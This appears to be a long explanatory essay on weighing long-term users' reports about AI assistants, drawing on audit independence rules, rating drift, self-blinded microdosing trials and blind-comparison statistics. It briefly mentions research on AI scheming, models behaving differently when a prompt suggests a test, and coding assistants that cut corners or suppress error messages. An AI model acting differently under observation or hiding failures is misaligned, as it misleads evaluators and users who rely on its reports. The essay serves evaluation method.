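Suppose voters reject both answers in 16% of a model's contests in January and 24% in June. Over the same months, the rejection rate among frozen pairs without that model rises by 7 points. Subtracting those 7 points from the model's June rate leaves 17%, so the model has barely changed relative to the frozen pairs. If its June rate had instead been 33%, the adjusted rate would be 26%, and the remaining increase of 10 points would be a good reason to check whether the company had altered the model.

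Subtracting the same number of points from every model is crude, but rejections rose at similar rates for weak, middling and strong pairs, at 1.63, 1.76 and 1.75 points a month. The adjustment would also have worked if everyone had started asking harder questions, since that would have raised rejections for all the models together, so its success doesn't prove that the voters had become pickier. The cause hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether one model got worse.

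Arena already uses a frozen model for a related purpose. In *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the site, then called LMArena, fixed the score of one open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 so that scores from different periods share a scale. These scores show how far other models are above or below Mixtral, but not whether voters would still find Mixtral's answers acceptable.

Frozen models also have to remain available. OpenAI maintained its dated versions for only a few months in 2023, according to AI as Normal Technology, whereas anyone with a copy of an open model can keep running it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest a stricter comparison, in which people judge the same saved answers to the same prompts again, which would keep the prompts fixed as well as the model.

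Some drift in ratings is worth keeping. If people now need AI for harder work, an assistant that hasn't improved serves them less well, and a company that wants to know whether they will keep paying for it should look at the unadjusted ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend reporting both adjusted and unadjusted ratings.

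## What independence rules for evaluators imply for users

Subtracting standard drift can correct for a judge who has become harder to please, but not for one who is fond of the system, helped to shape it or earns money from it. Other professions handle such problems by restricting who may judge and for how long, and accountants have especially detailed rules.

An auditor checks a company's accounts for investors, who rely on the auditor's opinion because they can't repeat the work. The international code of ethics for accountants, which appears in ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), requires auditors to be independent in two senses. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would make a reasonable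 and informed outsider doubt the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism.

A user can be independent without appearing so, and vice versa. A reviewer with free access to Claude may judge it fairly, but readers can't know that. Someone who pays full price and has no link to Anthropic looks independent, but may have grown attached to Claude after confiding in it every night for a year. Rules about appearance are better at identifying financial ties than affection, which often leaves no records.

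### The five threats, applied to users

The code lists five kinds of threat to an accountant's independence. People who use AI face a fairly close counterpart to each, though the code doesn't cover them.

| Threat | How it distorts judgment | An accountant's case | An AI user's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The evaluator stands to gain or lose | The auditor owns shares in the client | A reviewer gets free early access to new models and wants to keep it |
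| Self-review | The evaluator is checking their own work | The auditor prepared the data under review | A writer judges an assistant that runs on the writer's own instructions and a year of saved memories |
| Advocacy | The evaluator has publicly taken a side | The auditor promotes the client's shares | A video-maker has built an audience on tutorials for one product |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the evaluator too sympathetic | The auditor has worked with the client for many years | A user has talked to the same assistant every evening for a year |
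| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the evaluator | The client threatens to dismiss the auditor | A consultant's whole workflow depends on one company's tools, and they fear losing access after a bad review |

Under the code, buying a product is usually harmless if the purchase is ordinary and at arm's length, so a normal subscription wouldn't count against a user. But an audit team may accept gifts only if their value is "trivial and inconsequential". Six months of free access to a $200-a-month plan is worth $1,200, which most reviewers would not call trivial.

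The code also sets thresholds for financial dependence. If a listed company or similar client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues an opinion. After five such years, it must normally give up the audit. A video-maker who earns $24,000 of a $60,000 income from Claude tutorials depends on them for 40% of that income. The comparison is loose because the money comes from viewers and advertisers, not from Anthropic, but the video-maker would still lose income by advising everyone to switch to Gemini.

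Familiarity may be a bigger problem for AI users than for auditors, because an attached user is judging the thing they are attached to, while an auditor who grows close to a client's managers is judging the accounts. Under the code, the familiarity threat shrinks when a manager whom the auditor knows well leaves the client. Replacing a model might weaken a user's familiarity in the same way, but the reaction to GPT-4o's removal suggests that attachment to the old model can also make users resent its replacement.

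### Time limits

The code acknowledges that long experience has benefits, describing an understanding of the client as "fundamental to audit quality" in the same sentence that warns of the familiarity threat. As a compromise, it lets people in key roles on audits of listed companies and similar clients serve for seven years in total before they must take a break. The break is five years for the partner who leads the audit, three for the partner who reviews its quality, and two for other key partners. A lead partner who serves four years and takes three off can return for only three more, because a break of less than five years doesn't restart the count.

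These limits are stricter than they used to be. *Changes to the Code Addressing the Long Association of Personnel* (2017), from IESBA, the board that writes the international code, let lead partners return after as little as three years where local law set a shorter break. That concession covered only audits of periods beginning before 15 December 2023. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the lead and reviewing partners to rotate at least every five years, according to Lennox's *Auditor tenure and rotation*.

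A seven-year limit could not apply to users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released only in November 2022. Years are also a poor measure of familiarity with an assistant, since an auditor may spend a few weeks a year with a client while a user may open Claude five times a day. The code lists the frequency of contact and the closeness of the relationship among the factors that matter.

A compulsory break would also be worse for users than for auditors, because Claude Code changes so often that someone who stopped using it for a year would know little about the current version when they returned.

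The code has a more suitable rule for firms where only a few people understand a client well enough to lead its audit. A regulator may exempt those people from rotation, on conditions such as regular review by an outsider. The equivalent for AI would be to keep the experienced user as an evaluator and have a second person who has no history with the system review the same conversations.

### What happens when auditors change

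According to Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, supporters of compulsory rotation say that long relationships make auditors too trusting, while opponents say that rotation loses what auditors have learned about their clients. Both could be right, in which case the effect on quality depends on whether the gain in skepticism is larger than the loss of knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that the lost knowledge matters. Lennox quotes the US General Accounting Office, which concluded in 2003 that forcing companies to change audit firms might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, partly because the new firm lacks the old one's knowledge. CPA Practice Advisor (2020), a trade publication, reports on a study of partner rotation that found no improvement in the first year or two and some evidence that quality fell under a new partner.

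However, new auditors and bad accounts may be linked because bad accounts lead companies to change auditors. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2018), Singer and Zhang point out that companies with poor accounts are more likely to quarrel with their auditors and replace them. Such companies would tend to have new auditors even if inexperience did no harm. To avoid this problem, Singer and Zhang studied only serious errors that arose and were corrected under the same auditor. Their sample was 3,465 misstatements by American companies over 14 years, according to the business magazine CFO.

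In one study, auditors who had worked with a client longer took longer to deal with errors, but after the first ten years, extra years made no significant difference. This is evidence that newer auditors have an advantage, although the sample can't include errors that nobody found, and an auditor who is too trusting may leave more of those.

*Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* shows that long and short relationships between auditors and clients differ from the start, in ways that are also related to audit quality. Comparing ten-year relationships with two-year ones therefore mixes the effect of time with the effect of which pairs stay together. When the researchers followed the same pairs over time, they found no evidence that quality changed.

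It is easy to make the same mistake with AI users. Suppose half of an assistant's new users rate it 8 out of 10 and the other half rate it 5. Those who gave it a 5 leave within the year, and nobody changes their rating. A survey would then show an average rating of 8 among one-year users and 6.5 among newcomers, and an analyst might attribute the 1.5-point gap to familiarity. Following the same people for a year would show that the gap arose because the less satisfied users left.

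The audit research gives little reason to expect that replacing long-term evaluators with new ones would improve judgments. But auditors, unlike ordinary users, are professionally trained, have reviewers who check their work and can be disciplined. These safeguards may be why long service does so little visible harm among auditors.

### Co-authors and caretakers

Research funders commonly bar scientists from reviewing a grant application by a recent co-author. The US National Science Foundation, for example, has long treated co-authorship within the previous 48 months as a conflict of interest. Under a similar rule, someone who finished a novel with Claude last spring would be ineligible to review Claude for years.

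Only part of the reasoning behind independence rules applies to users. A scientist may favour a co-author in the hope of a favourable review in return, but a novelist who writes with Claude has no such reason to favour it. Co-authors also share a reputation, though, and that concern does apply to the novelist. If the novelist tells readers that Claude writes clichés, those readers may start looking for clichés in the novel.

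The ape-language research of the 1960s to 1980s had no such rule, and the people who raised or taught the animals often judged their abilities. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised the chimpanzee Washoe and taught her signs from American Sign Language. Francine Patterson taught the gorilla Koko and was also her main interpreter.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares the ape research of that period with current research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals it shouldn't have. The paper criticises the ape research for attributing human traits too readily, relying too much on anecdotes and description, and lacking a strong theory. Its warning is for scientists who study scheming, but long-term users of AI are arguably more tempted to see human traits in their subject than Washoe's caretakers were, because they too spend months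 with it and it replies in fluent English.

The caretakers reasonably responded that an ape might sign freely only with people it knew. A stranger would then underestimate its ability, just as someone who tries an assistant in an empty account may underestimate its usefulness to a person whose projects it has on file. But a test can remove the caretaker's influence without changing the familiar setting. In some of the Gardners' tests, Washoe named pictures that the person recording her signs couldn't see.

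Herbert Terrace, whose team raised the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, at first thought that Nim was producing simple sentences. After studying videotapes of the sessions, he concluded in 1979 that Nim had largely been imitating the teachers or responding to their prompts. Terrace was no more independent than before, but the tapes let him see what the teachers had done just before Nim signed. A user who believes that an assistant shares their opinions might likewise change their mind after rereading saved conversations and finding that they had stated each opinion first.

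### What proposals for AI evaluation require

Accounting has strongly influenced proposals for checking AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information examine leading developers' safety and security claims. The lead auditor would hold no shares directly in the company, and everyone else on the audit would disclose any they had. Audit firms would avoid relying on one client for a material part of their revenue, and their pay wouldn't depend on what they found. Anyone moving from an AI company to an auditor, or the reverse, would have to wait out a cooling-off period.

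Applying these rules strictly might leave too few auditors, because many experts own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that if a long cooling-off period is impractical, a recent employee could work on a specific technical question while someone else leads the audit. Long-term users could fill a similar role. A programmer with a year's experience of Claude Code could show an audit team where it tends to cut corners, and the team could then measure how often that happens.

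A second document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), advises outside evaluators on how to run tests but sets no rules on their independence. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members (nine countries and the European Union) work together on measuring advanced AI. The document covers tests graded by a program or another model. It leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as flattering users or refusing requests.

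Its advice to check automated grades against human judgments on a representative sample is still useful here, as is its warning that automation can favour whatever is easy for a machine to score. But agreement with human graders is less reassuring if the graders share a bias. Graders who all use the assistant under test every day may be biased by their fondness for it, and replacing them with a language model risks introducing that model's preference for its own answers.

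### Witnesses or auditors?

Auditing rules would exclude most long-term users, because the experience that makes them worth hearing also compromises their independence. One option is to treat them as witnesses. An auditor must not have a stake in the result, because investors rely on the auditor's overall opinion without redoing the audit. A court compares a witness's account with other evidence and draws its own conclusion, so it can hear from a victim, a business partner or the accused's mother. If a long-term user also mainly contributes an account of what they saw, and someone else will weigh it, their lack of independence is no reason to refuse to hear it.

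Everyday users are also well placed to notice things that evaluators may miss. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, models may behave differently when something in a prompt suggests a test. A user's request for help with a real invoice is unlikely to do that. The network also warns that a provider's settings can degrade a model in ways that are hard to detect from average scores, as happened to some Claude users in August 2025.

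The accountants' code draws a similar distinction between witnesses of fact and expert witnesses. An auditor who testifies from direct knowledge in a case involving a client creates no threat to independence, even if the answer to a question includes an expert opinion. The code forbids an auditor from appearing as an expert witness for a listed client, with exceptions such as appointment by the court. This supports the argument only indirectly, because the rule concerns whether the auditor can remain independent, not whether the court should believe them.

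The weakest premise is that users mainly report what they saw, because most reports about character are opinions based on sessions that the user has partly forgotten. Courts hear character witnesses, who are often friends of the accused, without treating them as neutral experts. A user's opinion of an assistant's honesty should be considered on the same terms, and given more weight if the user can describe the incidents behind it.

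#### Courts rank witnesses too

Users' interests still matter when users are called witnesses. Courts give less weight to a witness who stands to gain, had a poor view of the event or keeps changing the story. If readers have to ask the same questions about users, they still seem to be testing for independence, even if they don't call it that.

It has come back in a weaker form, though. An auditor with shares in the client has to sell them or stand down, whatever the auditor would have concluded. A witness with an interest can still give evidence, and how much the interest matters depends on what the witness says. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an assistant flatters people more than its rivals do. If it does, a fond user says so 40% of the time, and a user with no bond says so 70% of the time. If it doesn't, the fond user wrongly says that it does 5% of the time, and the user with no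 bond 15% of the time. The table shows how likely it is that the assistant flatters people more than its rivals do, given what one of these users says.

| Who reports | "It flatters me more than others do" | "It doesn't" |
|---|---|---|
| Fond user | 89% | 39% |
| User with no bond | 82% | 26% |

The fond user's praise is weak evidence, since it lowers the chance only from 50% to 39%. But their complaint is the most informative of the four statements, because a fond user seldom complains without cause. A rule that excluded everyone with a bond would exclude that complaint too. These percentages are invented. If the user had a grudge instead, their praise would be more informative than their complaints.

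#### Evaluators have interests of their own

Evaluators may not be neutral either. Brundage and colleagues note that even when an auditor's pay doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may believe that future work or continued access does. Letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and the paper calls for progress on other ways of paying for audits by the end of 2026. Some of its contributors work for organisations that already test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could gain work if the proposal succeeds. This doesn't show that their findings are wrong, but a subscriber who pays $20 a month and wants nothing else from OpenAI has less financial reason to please it than an evaluator who hopes to be hired again.

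Evaluators are probably long-term users too. People who test AI for a living often use it to write code and reports, so they may have a favourite assistant, a set of saved instructions and a workflow that depends on both. The safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose are mostly about money and employment. An audit firm could satisfy them even if everyone on its team had used the audited company's assistant every day for two years.

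This objection is a good reason to judge evaluators by their actual interests instead of their titles, but it doesn't put users on the same level as professional evaluators. When an evaluator publishes the prompts, answers and scoring method, a rival can find the mistakes. A user's comment that "it just feels more honest" gives a rival no such means of checking it. Users and professional evaluators also tend to err for different reasons. If an evaluator who wants another contract and a user attached to the assistant both report that it hides its mistakes, neither the hope of more work nor affection easily explains the agreement.

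The witness argument no longer applies when a user's report is the verdict. A newspaper that asks one columnist to name the most honest assistant is using that person as an auditor, because most readers will never see the conversations behind the answer. A company that lets a panel of devoted customers decide whether a new model is ready for release is also using them as auditors. The columnist shouldn't have free access worth $1,200, and the panel should include people who have no favourite.

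## How to make a user's report usable as evidence

Readers of a user's report can seldom question the user, so they depend on what the user recorded at the time and what they did to guard against bias. The table lists the main safeguards, none of which corrects every problem.

| Safeguard | Bias it addresses | Cost | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing length of use, paid ties and attachment | Readers taking an interested view for a neutral one | A few sentences | The bias itself |
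| Logs and exact versions | Faulty memory, and blaming the wrong component | Storage and loss of privacy | The user's choice of which logs to show |
| Predictions written before trying a new model | Choosing the criterion after seeing the answers | Ten minutes | The expectation |
| A clean account | The user's own instructions and memories | Rerunning the prompts | The company's default settings |
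| Equal time with each system | Familiarity and practice | Weeks with a system the user may like less | Attachment from before the test |
| Several informants, chosen by someone other than the system's admirers | One person's tastes, and the selection of fans | Money and organisation | Biases the informants share |
| Hidden and shuffled names | Loyalty and expectation | An afternoon or more | Recognition by style, and a taste for flattery |

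### Records, accounts and informants

Disclosure helps readers judge which way a user's bias probably runs, though it doesn't reduce the bias. A statement such as "Fourteen months of daily use, no money or free access from Anthropic, and I'd be upset to lose it" covers two of the five threats in the accountants' code, self-interest and familiarity. Users may misjudge their own attachment, so concrete questions help, such as whether they have named the assistant or would pay double to keep it. They should also list the other systems they have used in the past year, because having used better ones raises a user's standard.

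Logs let other people recount what happened, as the AMD group's session files did. A useful log includes the date, the settings, the full prompt and the exact version, though the version can be hard to find. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* mentions users' sense that a new, invisible model picker was routing their queries. Users who can't find the version can at least record the product and the time.

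The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In a study of when models disclose their identity, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), wording explained 26–37% of the variation and the choice of model 10–18%. A user who reports that Claude is more open about this than ChatGPT, but doesn't include the question, omits the larger influence. The proportions may differ for other behaviours.

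The main problem with publishing logs is privacy. A lawyer can't post a client's conversations, but can replace the names with invented ones and check that the behaviour still occurs. Users can also easily cherry-pick logs. Thirty random conversations from the past month are better evidence of how a system usually behaves than the worst three.

Users can turn saved conversations into tests. In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, ezyang recommends keeping tasks that a leading model has failed and trying them again on new models. If a model keeps adding code that suppresses error messages, the user can save the conversations up to that point and see whether a newer model does the same. A collection of one model's failures works well for tracking progress but is unfair for comparing systems. If systems A and B each succeed at a random 80% of tasks, B will pass about 80%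 of a test made up of A's failures, while A starts with a score of zero. The collection should therefore also include tasks that A did well. The saved text also contains A's earlier answers, which, as ezyang warns, may lead B to behave differently than if it had handled the conversation from the start.

Predictions are most useful when they include a criterion. Before trying a new model, a user might write, "I expect it to be colder, and I'll count it as colder if it ignores how I feel in more than five of ten messages about a bad day." A user who has spent a week reading that the model is cold will still look for coldness, but readers can see that the expectation came first. If the prediction fails, the user was probably judging the answers and not just confirming a belief.

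Rerunning ten prompts in a clean account takes perhaps half an hour. Giving two systems equal time is a much bigger commitment. A user could toss a coin each morning for a month to decide which system to work with that day, which would also keep them from giving their favourite all the easy jobs. They would spend about ten working days with a system they may like less, and this still couldn't make up for a year already spent with the other.

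Even a careful report covers only one user's experience, so someone impartial could draw ten names from a company's list of everyone who used the system for at least six months, including those who gave it up. Paid judges are an alternative. For *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent $132,400 to recruit and train people who compared how models handled social situations. They collected 17,676 votes, at about $7.50 each. At least three people judged every comparison, and all had to give written reasons. The models' ranking differed between scenes of conflict, friendship and romance, so informants who all use an assistant for the same purpose may agree on a description of its character that doesn't fit how it behaves in other uses.

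### A trial that users can run on themselves

A user can hide the systems' names without a laboratory or a public website by running a self-blinded trial. Participants arrange for the labels to be hidden and the order randomized, and they see the key only after recording their judgments. The model for this is a study of "microdosers", people who regularly take small doses of psychedelic drugs such as LSD. Many of them say microdosing improves their well-being and creativity. Like users who are fond of an assistant, they are sincere and experienced but expect good results.

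In *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues (2021) recruited people who already planned to microdose with their own drugs. Following online instructions, participants put microdoses in opaque capsules and left other, identical capsules empty. They packed the capsules into eight weekly envelopes, each with a QR code, then shuffled the envelopes and drew four, with an equal chance of getting four weeks of placebo, four weeks of microdosing or two weeks of each. Even the microdosing weeks included some empty capsules. Participants scanned each envelope's code so that the researchers knew what was inside but the participants didn't.

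Of the 1,630 people who signed up, 240 started and 191 finished. Almost three quarters of participants called themselves active advocates of psychedelic drug use.

After four weeks, the microdosing group had improved on well-being, mindfulness, life satisfaction and paranoia, as the anecdotes suggest. But the placebo group had improved too, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Mindfulness, for example, rose by 2.4 points with microdoses and 1.6 with placebos. The study can't exclude a real benefit, since the difference in well-being between the groups was 2.5 points with a margin of error of 5.6. Some participants found the result hard to believe. One participant who had noticed more vivid colours had taken only empty capsules.

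Ratings on the day of a dose showed small differences in mood, energy and creativity, but participants could partly tell what they had taken. They guessed correctly 72% of the time, compared with about 62% for someone who knew only that three capsules in four were empty. Once Szigeti and colleagues took the guesses into account, the only remaining difference was in how strongly people felt a drug effect. People who thought they had taken a microdose gave better ratings whether or not they had. However, participants guessed after giving their ratings, so some may have guessed "microdose" because they already felt good.

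In a later paper, *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023) used the guesses to estimate what the results would have been if participants couldn't tell what they were taking. They divided the first week's ratings into four groups according to what people took and what they guessed, then resampled the ratings so that exactly half the guesses were right. Only the effect on self-rated energy remained significant, and it was about 40% smaller. In simulated trials of a drug whose only effect was to raise expectations, the usual analysis found a false benefit 78% of the time and the adjusted one 3% of the time.

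A user can adapt this design to compare two AI systems:

1. Write 20 prompts typical of your own use before seeing any answers.
2. Have a friend or a short script send each prompt to both systems, label the answers "left" and "right" at random, and keep the key. The labels must change from prompt to prompt, or recognising one answer will reveal all the others.
3. For each pair, choose an answer, quote the words that decided it, and guess which system wrote it.
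4. Open the key only after the last choice.

The user has to choose, because Ansari and colleagues found that AI judges tend to prefer their own answers even when the names are hidden.

Single answers won't reveal traits that appear only in long work. To test for those, the friend could connect one plain chat window to system A in some weeks and system B in others, in random order, much like the weekly envelopes, though the window would probably lack some features of the companies' own apps.

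The quotation in step 3 matters because people often misreport their own reasons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, praised it as accurate. A long-term user might notice more than these strangers reading unfamiliar text, but a choice recorded on the spot is still safer evidence than a reason given afterwards.

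### How many comparisons are enough?

A user with no preference would choose each system about half the time, but luck could easily produce 12 choices out of 20 for one of them. The usual standard is to accept a preference only if a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, would occur less than 5% of the time by chance. For 15 choices out of 20, the probability is

$$2 \times \frac{\binom{20}{15}+\binom{20}{16}+\dots+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = 2 \times \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 4.1\%$$

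In 20 comparisons, a user who chooses at random has an 11.5% chance of picking the same system at least 14 times, so 15 choices are needed to bring that probability below 5%. Someone who prefers A's answers 70% of the time will choose A 14 times on average, and will reach 15 only about 42% of the time. With 50 comparisons, the user needs 33 choices for the same system (a probability of 3.3%), and someone with the same 70% preference will reach that number about 78% of the time.

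| Comparisons | Choices needed | Success with a true 60% preference | With 70% | With 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | – | – | – |
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 15% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 42% | 80% |
| 50 | 33 | 24% | 78% | 99% |

The first row applies to a real test on a website where visitors could choose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT 5 vs GPT 4o*. Someone with no preference has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the same model in all five rounds of the shortest test, so even that result is weak evidence of a preference.

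A result of 14 out of 20 doesn't prove that the user has no preference, because it is compatible with the user preferring A anywhere from about 48% to 85% of the time. The user should also fix the number of comparisons in advance, because stopping as soon as the count looks convincing makes a chance result more likely to pass for a real preference. The prompts need to differ, since 20 runs of one prompt show only which system this user prefers for that prompt.

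### When the user recognises the voice

Long-term users may recognise a system by its voice even when its name is hidden. Disguising the voice could prevent this, but it would also remove some of what the user is judging, because character traits such as warmth and candour show in how an assistant phrases things.

Experience writing with AI does seem to make people better at recognizing AI-written text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Can Humans Tell?* that 1,054 participants couldn't reliably distinguish AI-written news from human writing. But in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that five people who often wrote with AI caught 93% of AI-written articles. Four people who didn't write with AI caught 57% and misjudged about half of the human articles. Paraphrasing the AI's articles hardly affected the experienced group's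 accuracy. One of the five, who had never used Claude, caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's, although three others who were new to Claude had no such trouble.

Telling one AI from another is a different task and may be harder. Researchers who tried to tell two models apart by eye were right 60–70% of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*, though they may not have used either model daily.

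Asking for a guess after every choice measures how well a particular user can identify the systems when their names are hidden. If the user guesses right in about 10 of 20 pairs, the names were effectively hidden. If they guess right in 18, the trial was close to an open comparison and should be described that way in the report. With more pairs, the wrong guesses become informative too. The invented results below are for someone who has used A for a year and compares 50 pairs.

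| | Chose A's answer | Chose B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed correctly (36 pairs) | 30 | 6 |
| Guessed wrongly (14 pairs) | 4 | 10 |

The user chose A's answer 34 times, which passes the test. But in the 14 pairs where they mistook B's answer for A's, they chose B's answer 10 times. They chose the answer they *believed* was A's in 40 of the 50 pairs. If they had instead chosen A's answer in 10 of those 14 pairs, their preference for A would have held even when they misidentified the answers.

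Loyalty could explain the pattern in the table. Alternatively, the user may like A's usual voice, and B may have happened to sound more like A than A did in those 14 pairs. The user would then have been consistently choosing a real quality of the answers. The user's guesses alone can't separate these explanations, which is also why the adjustment from the microdosing study doesn't transfer easily to AI. Participants who recognised a microdose mostly did so from bodily and perceptual sensations that had little to do with whether they were happier, so removing the effect of the guess did little harm. But removing the effect of recognising an assistant's voice could also remove an honest preference for that voice.

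Recognizing the source of an answer doesn't always influence how people rate it. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and therapists read answers from AI systems and human therapists. They could tell the two apart much better than chance, but that ability did not significantly predict their ratings. However, they had no year-long history with either source, so loyalty was less likely to affect their ratings.

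A tester can leave the models' voices alone, as Surge AI did, ask for short, plain answers, as the GPT-5 website did, or have another model rewrite every answer in a neutral style. Rewriting probably makes it harder for people to recognise the model, but much of the evidence of authorship remains. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell which of five chat models had written a text. It was right about 97% of the time on the original answers, 91% after paraphrasing, 92% after translation into Chinese and 58% after summarising. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The models evidently differ in what they include as well as in how they word it.

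Rewriting is more useful as a second test than as a replacement for the first. If a user chooses A in 70% of the original pairs and 55% of the rewritten ones, about 15 points of the preference depended on something the rewriting removed. That could be the voice or the user's ability to recognise it. A rewriter may also delete doubts that an assistant candidly expressed about its own answer, so the user should keep both versions and report both results. The 70% is the relevant figure for a person choosing an assistant to talk to every day.

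### From an impression to a claim

Blind choices show which answers a user prefers, but not whether a complaint such as "it has become evasive" is true. Nobody can test that sentence as it stands, because it doesn't say what the assistant does, when it does it or how often. A testable version needs a situation, a behaviour and a frequency:

> When I paste two drafts and ask which is better, the assistant sometimes doesn't make a clear choice in its first answer. In June, this happened in 2 of 20 requests. In December, it happened in 9 of the same 20, and in 8 of them in a clean account.

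If the true rate hadn't changed, a gap as large as the one between 2 and 9 would occur only about 3% of the time. The clean account makes it unlikely that the user's own instructions and memories caused the rise. Someone else can run the same 20 requests, and if they get a different count, the disagreement will be about the system's behaviour rather than people's impressions of it.

The description of the situation should include whatever could change the answer, such as how strict the prompt's constraints are and whether it supplies reference material. Itzhak and colleagues found that users vary both. In this example, how much the drafts differ also matters, because declining to choose may be the honest answer when two drafts are equally good. The user could therefore include five pairs in which one draft has an obvious flaw, such as a missing ending. Most people would call an assistant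 evasive if it still wouldn't choose.

The user should write down a definition of "evasive" before counting, and ideally have someone else classify the answers without seeing the dates. Giving the same requests to a frozen reference model would help show whether the person classifying had become stricter. The count doesn't establish whether "evasive" is a fair word for the behaviour. A developer might call it "balanced", but the two sides can disagree about the word and still agree on the 9 out of 20.

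### What a pile of reports can show

Most users won't do any of this, but their reports are still useful. Drug regulators have dealt with similar reports for decades. In Britain, doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect through the Yellow Card scheme without proving that the drug caused it. These reports can alert regulators to rare reactions that trials were too small to reveal.

Reports of a drug's side effects can't show how common those effects are. Suppose a million people take a drug and 300 report dizziness. If one in ten people who get dizzy reports it, 3,000 people were dizzy, or 0.3%. If one in a hundred does, the figure is 30,000, or 3%. Nobody knows the reporting rate, and a newspaper story about the drug can multiply the reports even if no more people get dizzy. Some of the 300 would also have been dizzy without the drug. Counts of complaints about an AI system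 have all of these problems, and outsiders often don't know how many people use the system either.

Regulators get around part of the problem by looking at the mix of complaints instead of the number. Suppose 40 of 200 complaints about assistant A mention evasiveness, compared with 50 of 1,000 complaints about other assistants. The ratio is

$$\frac{40/200}{50/1{,}000} = \frac{20\%}{5\%} = 4$$

Evasiveness is four times as prominent among complaints about A. This doesn't mean that A is four times as evasive, since its users may care more about evasiveness, have read about it on a forum, or have little else to complain about. But the ratio doesn't rise just because A has more users, and a high ratio is a good reason to run the 20 requests.

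A single report can be stronger evidence if it shows that a problem stops and returns when the user changes one thing. Doctors pay particular attention when a symptom disappears after a patient stops taking a drug and returns when the patient starts again. A user can run a similar test by switching an assistant's memory off and on. If the assistant repeatedly gives straight answers with memory off and evasive ones with it on, memory is probably involved.

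*Keeping the promise*, a critique of microdosing research, treats unblinded studies as a source of preliminary evidence. An ordinary user report can also provide preliminary evidence if it contains enough detail for someone else to follow up.

### A template for a user report

The entries on the right are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Assistant A, paid app, version 5.1 as shown in the settings, 2–4 December |
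| My history with it | 14 months, most working days; used B for about a week |
| Ties and attachment | I pay for it myself; no free access or income from it; I would miss it |
| My set-up | Memory on, 12 lines of instructions (attached); repeated in a clean account |
| What I expected beforehand | More refusals to choose than in June, written down on 1 December |
| Situation | I paste two drafts of a short story and ask which is better |
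| Behaviour | No clear choice in the first answer |
| Frequency | 9 of 20 requests, or 8 of 20 in a clean account; 2 of the same 20 in June |
| Comparison with another system | B, same 20 requests: 3 of 20 |
| Blind preference | Chose A's answer in 13 of 20 pairs; guessed the system correctly in 16 |
| Evidence | All prompts and answers attached, including those that don't support my claim |
| My overall impression | It has become evasive, though I still prefer working with it |
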